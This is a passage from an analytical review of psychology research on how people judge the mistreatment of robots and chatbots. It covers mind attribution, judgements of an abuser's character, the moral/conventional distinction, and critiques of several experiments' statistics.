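A story's plot can affect how much of a mind people attribute to a robot, even if nobody in the story mentions feelings. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which imagining people being kind to a robot led participants to attribute more of a mind to it. They also cite work in which people attributed a mind and the capacity for pain to digital characters who came to harm. A story about a mistreated robot usually includes both cruelty and someone who is kind, so it might increase mind attribution in both ways.

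People can also pick up contempt for machines from fiction. Pauketat and colleagues mention that "clanker" has spread online as a slur for robots and AI systems. The word comes from *Star Wars*, where soldiers use it for the droids they are fighting. Somebody who types it at a customer-service chatbot is borrowing a role from a story in which destroying machines is heroic. Some users of the slur are probably joking, and its popularity is not evidence of how many would defend an hour of cruelty to a chatbot that pleads.

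The effect of using chatbots is harder to predict than the effect of reading about them. According to a long-established theory known as Computers Are Social Actors, people respond to computers with the social habits they use with one another, without deciding to. Pauketat and colleagues report that later work has complicated the theory, with some studies suggesting that these responses develop with repeated exposure and others that they depend on how new the technology is. If the responses develop with exposure, experienced users should be more reluctant than beginners to abuse a chatbot, but if they depend on novelty, that reluctance may fade as the technology becomes familiar.

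It is hard to decide between them using surveys over time. Pauketat and colleagues describe a nationally representative survey in which 51 per cent of American adults thought in 2021 that AI might harm them personally, and 69 per cent that it might harm people in the United States. These worries had grown by 2023. ChatGPT appeared between the two dates, so millions of people had begun to use chatbots, but news reports about the dangers of AI had also multiplied. The figures also measure worry about harm by AI rather than attitudes to harming it.

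A correlation between chatbot use and concern for chatbots would be ambiguous for the same reason that players' tolerance of fictional wrongdoing is. People who find a companion chatbot endearing keep talking to it, while people who find it ridiculous delete the app, so after a year the remaining users would be unusually sympathetic even if using the chatbot had changed nobody. Random assignment would again help. Half of a group of newcomers could talk to a chatbot every day for a month while the other half used an ordinary search engine. Everyone could then judge both the man who torments his chatbot and the player who runs over a pedestrian.

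If daily use made people more lenient about the chatbot but not about the pedestrian, novelty would explain part of their original unease. If it made them stricter about the chatbot alone, they might have grown attached to it or come to believe that it can feel, and the researchers would have to ask which. An average change of zero would not show that use had no effect, because some users may grow fond of a chatbot while others tire of it. The researchers should therefore measure each person's judgements before and after, and look at how much the changes vary as well as their average.

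## The machine's mind or the person's character

The two leading moral explanations of people's unease about a man who torments a chatbot are that the chatbot may suffer and that his cruelty shows bad character. If people are concerned about suffering, their judgements should depend on what they believe about the machine's mind. If they are concerned about character, their judgements should depend on the man's conduct and motives, even when the machine plainly feels nothing. Most of the relevant experiments use robots.

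### Stabbing a robot that feels nothing

Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, told participants about George, a complex social robot, and Dr Richardson, who looks after it. Half read that Richardson often stabs a scalpel into George's sensors, and the other half that he often re-oils its circuits. They also read that George either could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear or had no emotional abilities. Each participant read one of the four combinations. The first experiment had 429 participants and the second 677, all from Prolific.

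The table shows how much each of the two changes affected the ratings. The percentages are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a rating that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. Each cell gives the result from the first experiment, then the second.

| What participants rated | Stabbing or re-oiling | Emotional abilities or none |
|---|---|---|
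| How right or wrong the act was | 55% and 49% | 0.1% and 0.1% |
| Whether George can feel pain | 1% and 2% | 8% and 14% |
| How kind and helpful Richardson is in general | 36% and 22% | under 0.1% and 2% |

George's emotional abilities affected beliefs about pain far more than the stabbing did, but they hardly affected judgements of the act. Among people who read about the stabbing, these abilities raised the average pain rating from 2.09 to 2.95 in the first experiment and from 1.57 to 2.73 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 7.

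That comparison averages over both acts, which makes it a slightly unfair test of the suffering explanation. If George has emotions, stabbing him might seem worse and re-oiling him kinder, and the two changes would cancel out in the average. The interaction effect, which measures this pattern, fell just short of statistical significance in both experiments (p = 0.079 and 0.082, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in twelve). The averages moved in the expected direction both times, which is better evidence than a single such result. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, emotional abilities made the stabbing seem between 0.1 and 0.3 points worse on a seven-point scale. The difference between stabbing and re-oiling was 2.8 points in the first experiment and 2.4 in the second. Beliefs about pain therefore probably contribute something, but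 most of the condemnation must come from elsewhere.

Respect for property could explain the condemnation in the first experiment, where Richardson stabs George because he envies the robot's creator. Readers could object that he is wrecking another person's work. In the second, Richardson is the creator himself. He is bored with the upkeep, and the text stresses that he knows he is harming the robot. Participants still gave the stabbing an average of 2.72, where 1 is "extremely wrong", compared with 2.33 in the first experiment. An objection to his character would explain well why they condemned him for damaging a robot he had built, although most of them doubted that it could feel pain.

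### Why the mind may come after the verdict

The stabbing did make people slightly more willing to believe that George feels pain. The psychologists Ward, Olsen and Wegner had found a much larger effect of this kind in 2013 and called it the "harm-made mind". The usual explanation is the theory of dyadic morality, according to which people think of every moral act as involving one party who acts and another who is acted on. When they see someone do deliberate harm without an obvious victim, they tend to complete the pair by assuming that the target of the act can feel pain.

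If this is right, many surveys can be misread. A respondent might read about the man and his chatbot, immediately think he is doing something wrong, and later say, when asked, that the chatbot can probably suffer. Across a thousand such respondents, mind attribution and condemnation will be correlated, and a researcher may conclude that people condemn the man because they think the chatbot suffers. But this respondent attributed suffering to the chatbot because she had already condemned the man. A third possibility is that pity for the chatbot shaped both her answers.

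Researchers often try to settle such questions with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, such as how much a cruel act increases condemnation by increasing perceived pain. But the researcher has to assume the order of the variables. If participants rated pain and condemnation in one sitting, a model in which condemnation affects perceived pain may fit the data equally well. To learn the direction, an experimenter has to change one of the two and see whether the other changes too.

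Wieringa and colleagues infer from a mediation analysis that people humanise and dehumanise a harmed robot at the same time. They asked about 18 capacities other than pain, such as feeling fear and making plans, and averaged the answers into a general measure of mind. The stabbing had no detectable overall effect on this measure (a change of −0.05 points in the first experiment and −0.01 in the second), but the analysis divided the result into two opposing parts. The stabbing raised the measure by 0.13 and 0.20 points through perceived pain, and lowered it by 0.18 and 0.21 points when perceived pain was held constant. Perhaps people feel for George automatically and then deny it a mind to justify what happened, though Wieringa and colleagues say that their data cannot show the cause.

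A more mundane explanation also fits the results. Suppose reading about the scalpel makes people slightly more willing to grant that George feels pain but doesn't change their other views of it. A reader who would have rated its pain at 2.7 now rates it at 3, but she still gives its other capacities the low ratings that usually accompany a 2.7. Compared with someone who read about the re-oiling and also answered 3, she will seem to be denying George a mind. The analysis will then show a positive effect through pain, a negative effect of about the same size, and a total close to zero. Wieringa and colleagues found this pattern, so their results do not establish that anyone dehumanised the robot.

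Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, varied visible harm and intention separately. Each of their 253 participants saw one picture of a hand holding out a taser or a flower in front of a face. The face was either human or robotic, and either unmarked or badly burned. The burn slightly increased mind attribution (3 per cent of the variation) and the perceived capacity for pain (4 per cent), but it made no significant difference to how right or wrong people found the gesture. Whether the hand held a taser or a flower made a large difference to that judgement (25 per cent) but no significant difference to mind attribution.

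Taken at face value, this counts against influence in either direction, since mind attribution and the moral verdict each changed without changing the other. However, neither half of the test is strong. The burn raised the robot's rated mind by only about 0.2 points, and any resulting effect on moral judgement would have been too small to detect with 253 people. A flower, like a taser, has a recipient, so the theory of dyadic morality allows both to increase mind attribution equally. A picture without a hand would have been a better baseline.

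Whether the face was human or robotic did affect the moral judgement. On a scale from 1 ("definitely wrong") to 7 ("definitely right"), participants rated pointing a taser at the human face 2.29 and at the robotic face 3.63. They rated offering the flower 5.07 for the human face and 4.35 for the robotic one. Both acts therefore drew stronger moral judgements when the face was human. Participants may have been thinking of the human's feelings, but a human face also differs from a robotic one in other ways, such as belonging to their own kind.

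### Describing what a machine can do

Researchers can partly escape this circle by telling people what abilities a machine has and then asking about harm to it. The experimenter chooses the abilities, so people's judgements about the harm cannot have influenced them. A conjoint experiment does this for many abilities at once. Market researchers, who use the method to find out what buyers value, might show people pairs of flats that vary at random in rent, size and distance from a station, and ask which flat they would take. They can then infer how much a station matters without asking directly, because flats near one are on average no cheaper or larger than the others. If people choose those flats more often, the station is the reason.

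In a conjoint experiment, 1,163 adults in the United States compared pairs of imaginary AIs and chose which one would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices. The AIs varied in 11 features, though each participant saw only seven, and most features had three levels, from "not at all" to "to a great extent". Participants were 24 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that acted on moral judgements to a great extent than one that did not do so at all. The difference was 22 points for expressing emotions, 18 each for recognising emotions and cooperating with humans, and 12 for trying to avoid damage. A human-like body added 16 points compared with no body. Language, autonomy and a complex program added between 9 and 11 points each, and great rather than moderate intelligence added 8.

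People gave the most protection to AIs that behave well and show feeling. Had people cared only about suffering, an AI that tries to avoid damage should have received more protection than one with moral principles. The pattern is still a moral one, since many people think that someone who treats others decently deserves decent treatment in return, but neither leading explanation includes a role for the victim's character.

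Participants had to choose one AI from every pair, even if they saw nothing wrong with harming either, so the results rank the AIs but don't show how wrong anyone considers the harm. The descriptions mentioned only behaviour. They said that an AI "expresses" emotions but not whether it has any, so participants may have inferred different things.

In *When does “no” mean no?* (2023), Anastasiia Grigoreva, Joshua Rottman and Arber Tasimi report four experiments on blame and punishment for sexual assaults against robots. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) summarises them for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Victim characteristics sway moral views on sexual assault of sex robots*. In the first, 790 participants read a text that presented sex robots as able to think and act, as able to feel, or as mere mechanisms. They assigned more blame and punishment to the attacker when the robots were described as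 able to think or feel. The second experiment, with 389 participants, put the same contrast into a news story and had a similar result. Kara-Yakoubian reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so they cannot be compared with the effects in the George experiments.

Here a description of the machine's mind changed the verdict, while George's emotional abilities hardly did. The kind of act may explain the difference. A scalpel ruins a sensor whether or not the robot has feelings, but whether a sexual act is an assault depends on whether the other party could have agreed or refused, and a mere mechanism can do neither. Participants in the first experiment rated the robots' capacity to consent, and those ratings, together with ratings of vulnerability to harm, statistically accounted for the difference in blame. This is another mediation analysis, with the usual weakness, but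 it would explain why participants also assigned more blame when the robot could think but not feel.

The other two experiments suggest that judgements don't depend only on the machine's mind. In one, with 532 participants, those who read about a "sex robot" blamed the attacker less than those who read about a "social robot". The last experiment, with 393 participants, compared robots with human sex workers and varied whether the man had paid for sex. People judged the assault less harshly if he had paid, and payment made more difference when the victim was a robot. Paying for a robot doesn't remove any of its capacities, so some participants may have reasoned instead that a man can do as he likes with what he has bought. The leniency towards men who assaulted human sex workers suggests that prejudice about the victims also played a part.

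### Robots with more human bodies

Two recent papers address appearance. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed people one of three videos of robot abuse, each about 35 seconds long. The victim was a spider-like robot, a simple two-legged robot or a humanoid. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three videos. Both papers report 201 participants from Prolific, including 107 men and 93 women, with an average age of 43.60 and an average anger rating of 3.77. The participants are almost certainly the same people, so the papers should count as one experiment, not as a finding and its replication.

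Viewers reported more anger over the two-legged robot (4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than over the spider-like one (3.04). The type of robot accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in anger and 3 per cent of the variation in guilt. Software that analysed viewers' faces through their webcams counted an average of 0.42 brief expressions of anger per person for the two-legged robot, 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the spider-like one.

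The robot's human shape may not be what made the abuse look worse, because the abuse was different in each video. A person pulled the legs off the spider one by one, whereas people laughed as they kicked and shoved the other two robots. Several viewers took the spider scene for an engineering exercise, and one thought that "it was probably a test to see how it would react". Engineers do test robots by damaging them, but such tests do not involve mockery. The additional anger may be a response to the laughter, and so to the character of the people rather than the shape of the robot. A video of someone dismantling the humanoid without laughing would help to separate the two explanations.

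The participants' written comments also support the explanation based on character. Many who had watched the two-legged robot or the humanoid criticised the people in the video. "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" one of them wrote. The 2026 paper separates viewers who put care and fairness far above loyalty, authority and purity from those who do so less, and its abstract associates judgements of character with the second group. The comments it quotes don't support that association, since both groups criticised the abusers' character. The paper doesn't report how many people made each kind of comment. Viewers had also answered a question about how they would have reacted to the same treatment of an animal, which may have led them to make the comparison with living victims.

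### The same abuse with a human victim

The ideal comparison would keep the abuse identical and change only the victim. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) came close by using footage from Corridor Digital, a visual-effects company. The company had filmed people kicking an actor, knocking boxes out of his hands and firing a gun at him, and had then replaced the actor with a computer-generated copy of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. Bartneck and Keijsers cut both versions into 16 clips, 14 showing abuse and two showing the victim fighting back.

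Bartneck and Keijsers recruited 166 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 127 of them for the main analysis. Of these, 59 had watched the human victim and 68 the robot. Participants rated each act on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") through 2 ("unacceptable") and 3 ("frowned upon") to 7 ("required"). Abuse of the human averaged 2.40 and abuse of the robot 2.53, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.275). They conclude that participants considered the two equally immoral.

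The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.36 points. The results are therefore compatible with no difference at all, but also with people being more lenient about the robot by 0.36 points, which is over half a standard deviation. To demonstrate equality, researchers would have to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter and then show that the whole interval lies within that range. This would take many more participants.

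The exclusions weaken the comparison further. Bartneck and Keijsers dropped everyone who had seen the film before or found the clips unrealistic. Of the 34 people who found them unrealistic, 23 had watched the human version. The remaining groups were therefore no longer the ones random assignment had created. With all 166 people included, abuse of the robot was rated 0.20 points more acceptable than abuse of the human, and the p value fell to 0.076.

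The clips are fiction. Boston Dynamics had published real videos in which its employees kick a robot or push a box out of its grip to show how well it recovers. Corridor Digital staged an escalating version of these demonstrations that ends with the robot holding its tormentors at gunpoint and making them carry the boxes. The film could be called a parody, though Bartneck and Keijsers don't use the word. They told no participants that it was staged and excluded those who doubted it was real. The remaining participants judged the beating as a real one, so their answers are little evidence of how people judge abuse they know is fictional.

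Participants did judge the human and robot victims differently when the victims fought back. They rated the human's retaliation 3.74 and the robot's 2.99, a difference of about half a standard deviation (p = 0.003). Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may think robots should be protected from harm but have no right to defend themselves, much as many people oppose cruelty to animals but don't think an animal has a right to attack its owner.

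### What people conclude about the abuser

If people condemn someone who mistreats a machine because of what it suggests about his character, they should also expect him to behave badly elsewhere. Wieringa and colleagues tested this with 16 statements about how Dr Richardson treats others, for example that he tries to help them. As the table above shows, participants who had read about him stabbing a robot thought him much less kind and helpful to people than those who had read about him re-oiling it.

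Wieringa and colleagues point out that people might simply dislike harmful actions of any kind. A man who repeatedly stabs a photocopier would probably not seem warm-hearted to many people either. Adding a photocopier to the experiment would show how much the inference about character depends on the target being a social robot.

One result of the second experiment is consistent with the asymmetry that Sparrow sees between cruelty and kindness to robots. He thinks that virtue requires a being that can feel and vice does not. Readers of the re-oiling story gave Richardson 3.40 out of 5 for kindness and helpfulness if the robot, George, had emotional abilities, but 3.06 if it had none. In the stabbing story, Richardson's cruelty counted against him, and George's abilities made no significant difference to the ratings. But Wieringa and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, and it did not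 appear in their first experiment.

Wang and colleagues tested Sparrow's claim more directly and did not confirm it. They tried seven kinds of curve to relate ratings of virtue to ratings of permissibility. A cubic curve fitted best, explaining 50 to 55 per cent of the variation, compared with 43 to 49 per cent for a straight line. Because they classify cubic curves as symmetrical, they conclude that praise and blame are symmetrical too.

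This conclusion doesn't follow from the choice of a cubic. Every cubic curve is symmetrical about the point where it stops bending one way and starts bending the other, but praise and blame balance only if that point falls on neutral treatment of a robot. Wang and colleagues also classify quadratic curves as symmetrical. But one side of a quadratic curve, or parabola, rises steeply and then levels off, as the graph would if people condemned cruelty more than they praised kindness. The average ratings at the two extremes, which lie equally far from the midpoint, are better evidence of symmetry than the type of curve, although the permissibility scale was unreliable.

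Several of the scenarios also involve human victims. In two of the worst, a doctor treats patients as disposable in experiments that move their minds into robot bodies, and a man vandalises his neighbour's mailbox, then damages a robot and blames it. In a slightly less bad one, a factory supervisor ignores the robots' safety warnings until one of them injures a worker. Readers can think badly of these people without having any opinion about robots. Some of the kind acts also benefit humans, as when an engineer gives away his repair methods. The study shows that people's opinion of someone's character changes a great deal with his behaviour, but only some of that behaviour is treatment of a machine.

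### Results that convention could also explain

Dr Richardson is close to being a stock character. An envious scientist who takes a scalpel to a helpless creature belongs in a horror film, and readers may have recognised the villain before they had any thoughts about George. The laughing men in the robot videos resemble the bullies of countless school stories. Convention could explain much of the anger at these people, and it could explain why viewers objected to a robot that fights back. Bartneck and Keijsers mention this possibility themselves, since films so often show robots rising up against their masters. (A moral explanation is available too, because a machine that attacks people would be dangerous in reality.)

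The lower blame for assaulting a sex robot might likewise reflect a shared expectation about what such a robot is for, but that would be a convention about products rather than fiction. The conjoint experiment offers a small test of whether the conventions of play extend to AI. If people felt free to abuse whatever exists for amusement, as they do with characters in a game, AIs made for entertainment should have received much less protection than others. They received 12 percentage points less than AIs made for companionship, but AIs that worked for a business received 10 points less and subjects of scientific experiments 8 points less. Entertainment AIs were therefore treated much like these other two groups, and only companionship AIs stood out.

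These results don't fit well with the view that mistreating a machine seems wrong mainly because people aren't used to seeing it. Few people are used to seeing a scientist re-oil a social robot either, yet participants rated this favourably, at 5.14 and 5.15 in the two experiments. In one of Wang and colleagues' scenarios, a woman runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm, and readers thought well of her even though this is very unusual behaviour.

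Readers condemned the stabbing almost equally whether George showed fear or explicitly had no emotional abilities. This result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people are following the familiar story of the abused robot. The audience's sympathy in such stories usually depends on signs of feeling, so a robot that shows fear should bring the story to mind much more readily. The result is equally hard to explain if people mainly object to the robot's pain, and easiest to explain if they were judging Richardson.

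The experiments on sex robots are hard for convention to explain for a different reason. Participants blamed the attacker more when the robot could think or feel, although the kind of assault stayed the same. Convention could explain this if these abilities turn a story about an appliance into a story about a victim, but the explanation would then depend on the same features that moral theories pick out, and it would no longer offer a competing prediction. The conjoint results raise a similar difficulty, because even having a complex program gave an AI some protection, and no well-known story makes a robot lovable for its complexity.

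None of these experiments told some participants that the abuse was part of a story or game and others that it was real. The closest comparison is an unplanned one in Bartneck and Keijsers' data, which excluded viewers who doubted the film or had seen it before. The published averages imply that the 14 excluded viewers of the robot clips rated the abuse about 3.0, compared with 2.53 among the 68 who remained. People who probably knew or suspected that the robot was fake therefore seem to have been more tolerant. However, the group is very small, and nobody assigned its members to be sceptical. The 25 excluded viewers of the human clips also showed no such leniency. Their average was about 2.4, almost the same as that of the remaining viewers. If fictional convention were at work, one would expect more leniency towards the human clips than the robot clips, because audiences have far more practice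 at watching actors pretend to be hurt than at watching computer-generated robots.

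## Moral and conventional judgements told apart by questioning

The experiments with George and the other robots varied the scenario. Another method is to keep the scenario fixed and question people about their judgements. An interviewer can ask someone who says it is wrong to insult a chatbot why she objects, or what would make it acceptable.

### Permission, custom and rules

The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed the best-known questions of this kind in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983). His moral/conventional task tests whether a person thinks a rule holds regardless of authority, place and custom. Children usually say that hitting another pupil would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it. They tend to say that calling the teacher by her first name would be fine if she didn't mind. Shen (2015), in *Children’s Conceptions of the Moral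 Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, reviews research in which three-year-olds already made this distinction in familiar cases, but children made it in unfamiliar cases only from about the age of eight.

Suppose a man whose parcel is late tells a delivery company's chatbot that it is stupid and worthless. Two respondents, Ana and Ben, both call this wrong but answer the further questions differently.

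| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| What if the company told customers they could insult it? | Then it's fine | Still wrong |
| What if everyone in another country talked to chatbots like that? | Fine there | Wrong there too |
| What if nobody had made a rule about it? | Then it's fine | Still wrong |
| Why is it wrong? | "You're supposed to be polite to customer service" | "It might get upset, and it's a nasty way to behave" |

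Ana treats the rule as etiquette, while Ben thinks it is a moral one. Ben gives his two moral grounds, the chatbot's feelings and the man's character, only in his last answer, when he is asked why. Without that question, an interviewer would learn that his objection is moral but not what it is about.

Ana's answers are less conclusive than they look. The company owns the chatbot, and an owner's permission often makes a moral difference. Taking a neighbour's bicycle is acceptable if she agrees, but taking it without her permission is morally wrong, not just impolite. Ana may have been thinking of the company's property, or of the employees who read the transcripts. The question about another country has a similar weakness, because she may imagine a place where people use insults as friendly banter. The interviewer should add that the man there means his insults seriously.

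The customs in these questions also concern real chatbots rather than fiction. To test for a fictional convention, an interviewer could describe a country whose games have always included sexual assault and whose players see nothing wrong with it. A respondent who says that those players do nothing wrong is treating the norm against such games as conventional. But Montefiore and Formosa's history of shooting games mainly explains why people accept virtual murder, whereas Turiel's questions begin with something people condemn. Researchers would therefore have to reverse the questions and ask whether it would be all right to play *Grand Theft Auto V* in a country where no game had ever included killing and the idea appalled everyone. A player who says no, but sees nothing wrong with playing it in his own country, treats his own tolerance as a local custom.

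Even Ben's answers don't show where his judgement came from, since people who grow up with a custom can come to think it binds everyone. The task can establish that someone now regards a norm as moral, but it can't rule out that this view began with a convention.

### Answers that don't go together

Ana and Ben are easy to classify because each of them is consistent. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues doubted that people generally are. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), they pointed out that researchers had nearly always asked about schoolyard harms. Their online survey used adult cases. In one, a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on watch, either in the present or three hundred years ago, when whipping was common. Respondents were much more willing to accept the whipping when it was set in the past. In another, about brutal military training,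 their judgements were affected by whether the authorities had approved the treatment. These are serious physical harms, so on Turiel's account neither custom nor authority should have made much difference.

Other researchers found the moral pattern in cases where nobody seemed to be harmed. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reported in 1993 that many people in Brazil and the United States, especially poorer respondents, thought offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, were wrong everywhere. Shaun Nichols reported in 2002 that people treated disgusting table manners, such as spitting into one's glass before drinking from it, more like a moral wrong than like ordinary rudeness. Someone who is merely disgusted by a scene in a game or a chatbot conversation might therefore say that it would be wrong in any country, whatever the authorities said, and researchers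 would put her in the same group as Ben.

Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza defended a modified version of Turiel's view in 2009. They repeated the survey by Kelly and colleagues with some changes and asked people to explain their answers. They concluded that people do set authority and custom aside when they think a harm is unjust or violates someone's rights. A respondent who accepts the old whipping may think the sailor knew he was risking that punishment, and so see no injustice in it. Defenders can also say that the other diners are victims when someone spits at the table.

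The reply about injustice is convincing, but it makes the task harder to use in studies of chatbots. If the moral pattern appears only when people see an injustice, researchers need to know whether a respondent thinks a chatbot can suffer one, which is a large part of what they hoped to learn from the task. They can still use it if they also ask for reasons and report mixed answers as mixed. For example, if a respondent would excuse the insults if the company allowed them, but not if they were customary abroad, that suggests the company's ownership of the chatbot matters to their judgement.

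### Children who saw someone hit a robot

Shen put a version of the task to 120 children and adolescents in the Seattle area, half aged eight or nine and half aged fourteen or fifteen. Each spent about eight minutes with "Momo". For half of each age group, Momo was a robot about 12 inches tall with an iPhone for a head. For the others, it was a virtual agent on the same iPhone, mounted on a stand, with the same software, face and voice. Momo talked about its hobbies and told a silly joke, and the robot could also shake hands and dance. Then a research assistant came in and asked Momo a question it couldn't answer. The assistant tried five times, grew frustrated, hit Momo on the head with a book and left. Momo looked dazed and said some of its memory was corrupted.

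An interviewer then asked whether it had been all right to hit Momo, and why. The interviewer also asked participants to imagine that people in Comoros hit such robots when they get frustrated, because "that's the way they do things there", and to say whether it would be all right in Comoros. Shen counted a participant as judging the blow a moral violation only if they said it was not all right, said it would not be all right in Comoros either, and gave at least one moral reason on behalf of Momo itself. The interviewer repeated the questions for a person, a pet and a basic mobile phone that doesn't talk. The table gives percentages, with a range where the robot and virtual-agent groups differed.

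| Who or what was hit | Ages 8–9: not all right | Ages 8–9: moral violation | Ages 14–15: not all right | Ages 14–15: moral violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momo as a robot | 100 | 93 | 90 | 43 |
| Momo as a virtual agent | 100 | 47 | 57 | 17 |
| A person | 100 | 97–100 | 93–100 | 87–97 |
| A pet | 100 | 100 | 97–100 | 93–100 |
| A basic phone | 67–70 | 3–4 | 30–47 | 0 |

Both age groups were more likely to see a moral violation when Momo was a robot than when it was a virtual agent, and the younger children were more likely than the adolescents to see one in either case. Each group had only 30 participants, and the result for the adolescents depends on which reasons count as moral. Shen counted the reason that Momo has feelings, even if the participant didn't add that the blow had hurt those feelings. Without that reason, the adolescents' figures fall to 30 per cent for the robot and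 13 per cent for the virtual agent. That difference is no longer statistically significant, but the difference between the age groups remains.

When Shen left out all reasons concerning Momo's physical welfare, just as many participants met the conditions for the robot, so having a body didn't only make people worry about physical damage. They talked mostly about the robot's feelings, and several said that these were real even though somebody had programmed them. One fourteen-year-old said that if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad".

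Some of the other adolescents also had moral grounds for objecting to the blow. Across both ages and both forms of Momo, 60 participants did not meet the three conditions. Of these, 36 still rated the blow at 5 or more on a nine-point scale of seriousness, and all 36 had mentioned harm to people, usually damage to somebody's property. That is a moral reason, but it concerns Momo's owner rather than Momo. Worries about character are also moral reasons that need not concern the robot. One fifteen-year-old said of people who get used to damaging robots, "what's to prevent you from doing that to your kid". That remark alone would not have met Shen's conditions, because it expresses no concern for the robot. The 43 per cent therefore measures how many adolescents regarded the robot as a moral patient, and it underestimates how many had moral grounds for objecting.

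Shen also describes a 2008 experiment by Freier that is closer to the case of Ana and Ben. Children of eight or nine watched a researcher play noughts and crosses with a virtual agent and call it stupid for a poor move. Ninety per cent of the children judged the insult a moral violation when the agent protested that its feelings were hurt and that it deserved respect, compared with only 47 per cent when it didn't protest. Freier did not require a moral reason for the judgement, so these percentages are not comparable with Shen's.

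Children may have concluded from the protest that the agent could be hurt. They may also have learned from it what to say, since the agent complained of injury and injustice, which are the standard reasons for calling something morally wrong. A chatbot that pleads with its abuser could influence respondents in both ways.

None of this tests whether fiction excuses mistreatment. The assistant was acting, but nobody told the participants until afterwards, and the interviewer asked about a different custom in real life, not about a game or story. The children who still objected to the blow in Comoros were probably not doing so out of respect for local custom, but their objection does not show whether they would have accepted it as part of a play.

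Shen asked parents about their children's experience of smartphones, robots, computers and video games, and none of this experience predicted whether a participant saw a moral violation. This is weak evidence about the influence of stories, because having watched a robot film counted for one point on a 12-point scale of experience with robots, and Shen did not record which film it was or what happened to the robot in it.

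An earlier study by Severson, which Shen also reviews, bears more directly on pretence. Children of seven and ten met a robot dinosaur called Pleo and answered questions about what it could do and feel. Each time they credited it with something, the interviewer asked whether they had to pretend it was so. Pretence explained little of what they said about Pleo and equally little of what they said about a stuffed animal, though they had credited the stuffed animal with hardly anything. The children seem to have answered literally, so their answers don't show what they do when they play. The study also gives reason for caution about applying any of these results to adults, since about half of the ten-year-olds judged it a moral violation to hit Pleo, compared with 12 per cent of adults.

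### Reasons in people's own words

Adults can write down their reasons. In the media study by Montefiore and colleagues, people judged what the character Casey did in a game, film or book and explained their ratings in a text box. One researcher sorted most of the explanations into themes, and a second checked the result. Of the explanations, 44 per cent broadly defended the act and 44 per cent broadly opposed it.

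The defenders largely agreed. The most common explanation, at 18 per cent of all responses, was that this was just fiction, and another 9 per cent said no real person came to harm. The opponents gave more varied reasons. Seven per cent said it was immoral or felt wrong, 6 per cent thought it wrong to enjoy or endorse such a thing, and another 6 per cent held the player or viewer responsible for making it happen. Smaller groups called it disgusting, said it made the real act seem normal, or complained that it felt too real.

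Montefiore and colleagues suggest that some of the opponents may be showing moral dumbfounding, which means holding a judgement they can't give a reason for, but add that their data do not establish this. By a rough count, it could apply to about a third of the opponents. The published themes account for 40 percentage points of opposition, of which about 14 consist of a bare verdict, disgust or a dislike of such media. (The last of these is close to what Montefiore and Formosa mean by taste.) Most of the remaining 26 points are reasons that philosophers have also given, such as the player's character or the effects on real behaviour. These people's disagreement about the reason does not mean that any of them lacked one.

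The defenders' most common explanation, "just a fiction", is also ambiguous. Montefiore and colleagues think it provides a moral reason, and it does if the respondent means that nobody gets hurt. She may instead mean that people expect such acts in stories, which is an appeal to fictional convention. Taken literally, the excuse covers both murder and sexual assault, which is Luck's original puzzle. Among people who read about murder, 55 per cent of explanations defended the act and 34 per cent opposed it, whereas for sexual assault the figures were 33 and 53 per cent. If "just a fiction" was rarer for sexual assault, people were using the excuse selectively, but we can't tell from the published figures because they combine the two acts for each reason.

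The questionnaire may have influenced some of the explanations. Six per cent of responses objected that the audience causes the act, and another 6 per cent defended it because the audience has no control. These responses may be weaker evidence that control matters to people than they seem, because everyone had rated how much control they had over Casey just before writing their explanations.

A text box is a poor way to detect dumbfounding in any case. In the original studies by Haidt and colleagues, an interviewer challenged each reason until the participant either gave up the judgement or admitted to having no reason left. Nobody challenged Casey's critics, so a woman who typed "It's simply repulsive" might have had plenty more to say.

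Even a long interview can mislead. The most famous story in these studies describes consensual incest between two adults and stipulates that no harm results. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman and colleagues asked participants what they believed about the story. Many did not accept that the act would be harmless, and others thought breaking such a norm was wrong in itself. Interviewers had treated these people as having no reason because the story ruled their reasons out. Once Royzman and colleagues gave them credit for their reasons, very few dumbfounded participants remained.

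Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that a person's judgement rests on it. They required participants to come up with the reason themselves and, in two of their studies, to apply it consistently to other cases. By that standard, few people judged on grounds of harm, and dumbfounding reappeared. The standard is fair but strict, since many people who rightly condemn a theft could not state a principle about property and apply it consistently to three new examples.

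The dispute bears directly on chatbots. Suppose researchers tell respondents that a chatbot feels nothing, and many still condemn a man for tormenting it, though they can't say why. These respondents may be dumbfounded or following a convention, but some may not believe the statement, just as many people didn't believe that the incest was harmless. Others may object to the man's character and not think of putting it that way. Researchers can check for disbelief by asking how likely it is that the chatbot feels something, and for the objection to his character by offering it as one of several reasons to choose from. To meet McHugh's point, they would then have to test whether people who choose that reason also judge him less harshly when he has a good motive.

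### Qualities that predict the verdict

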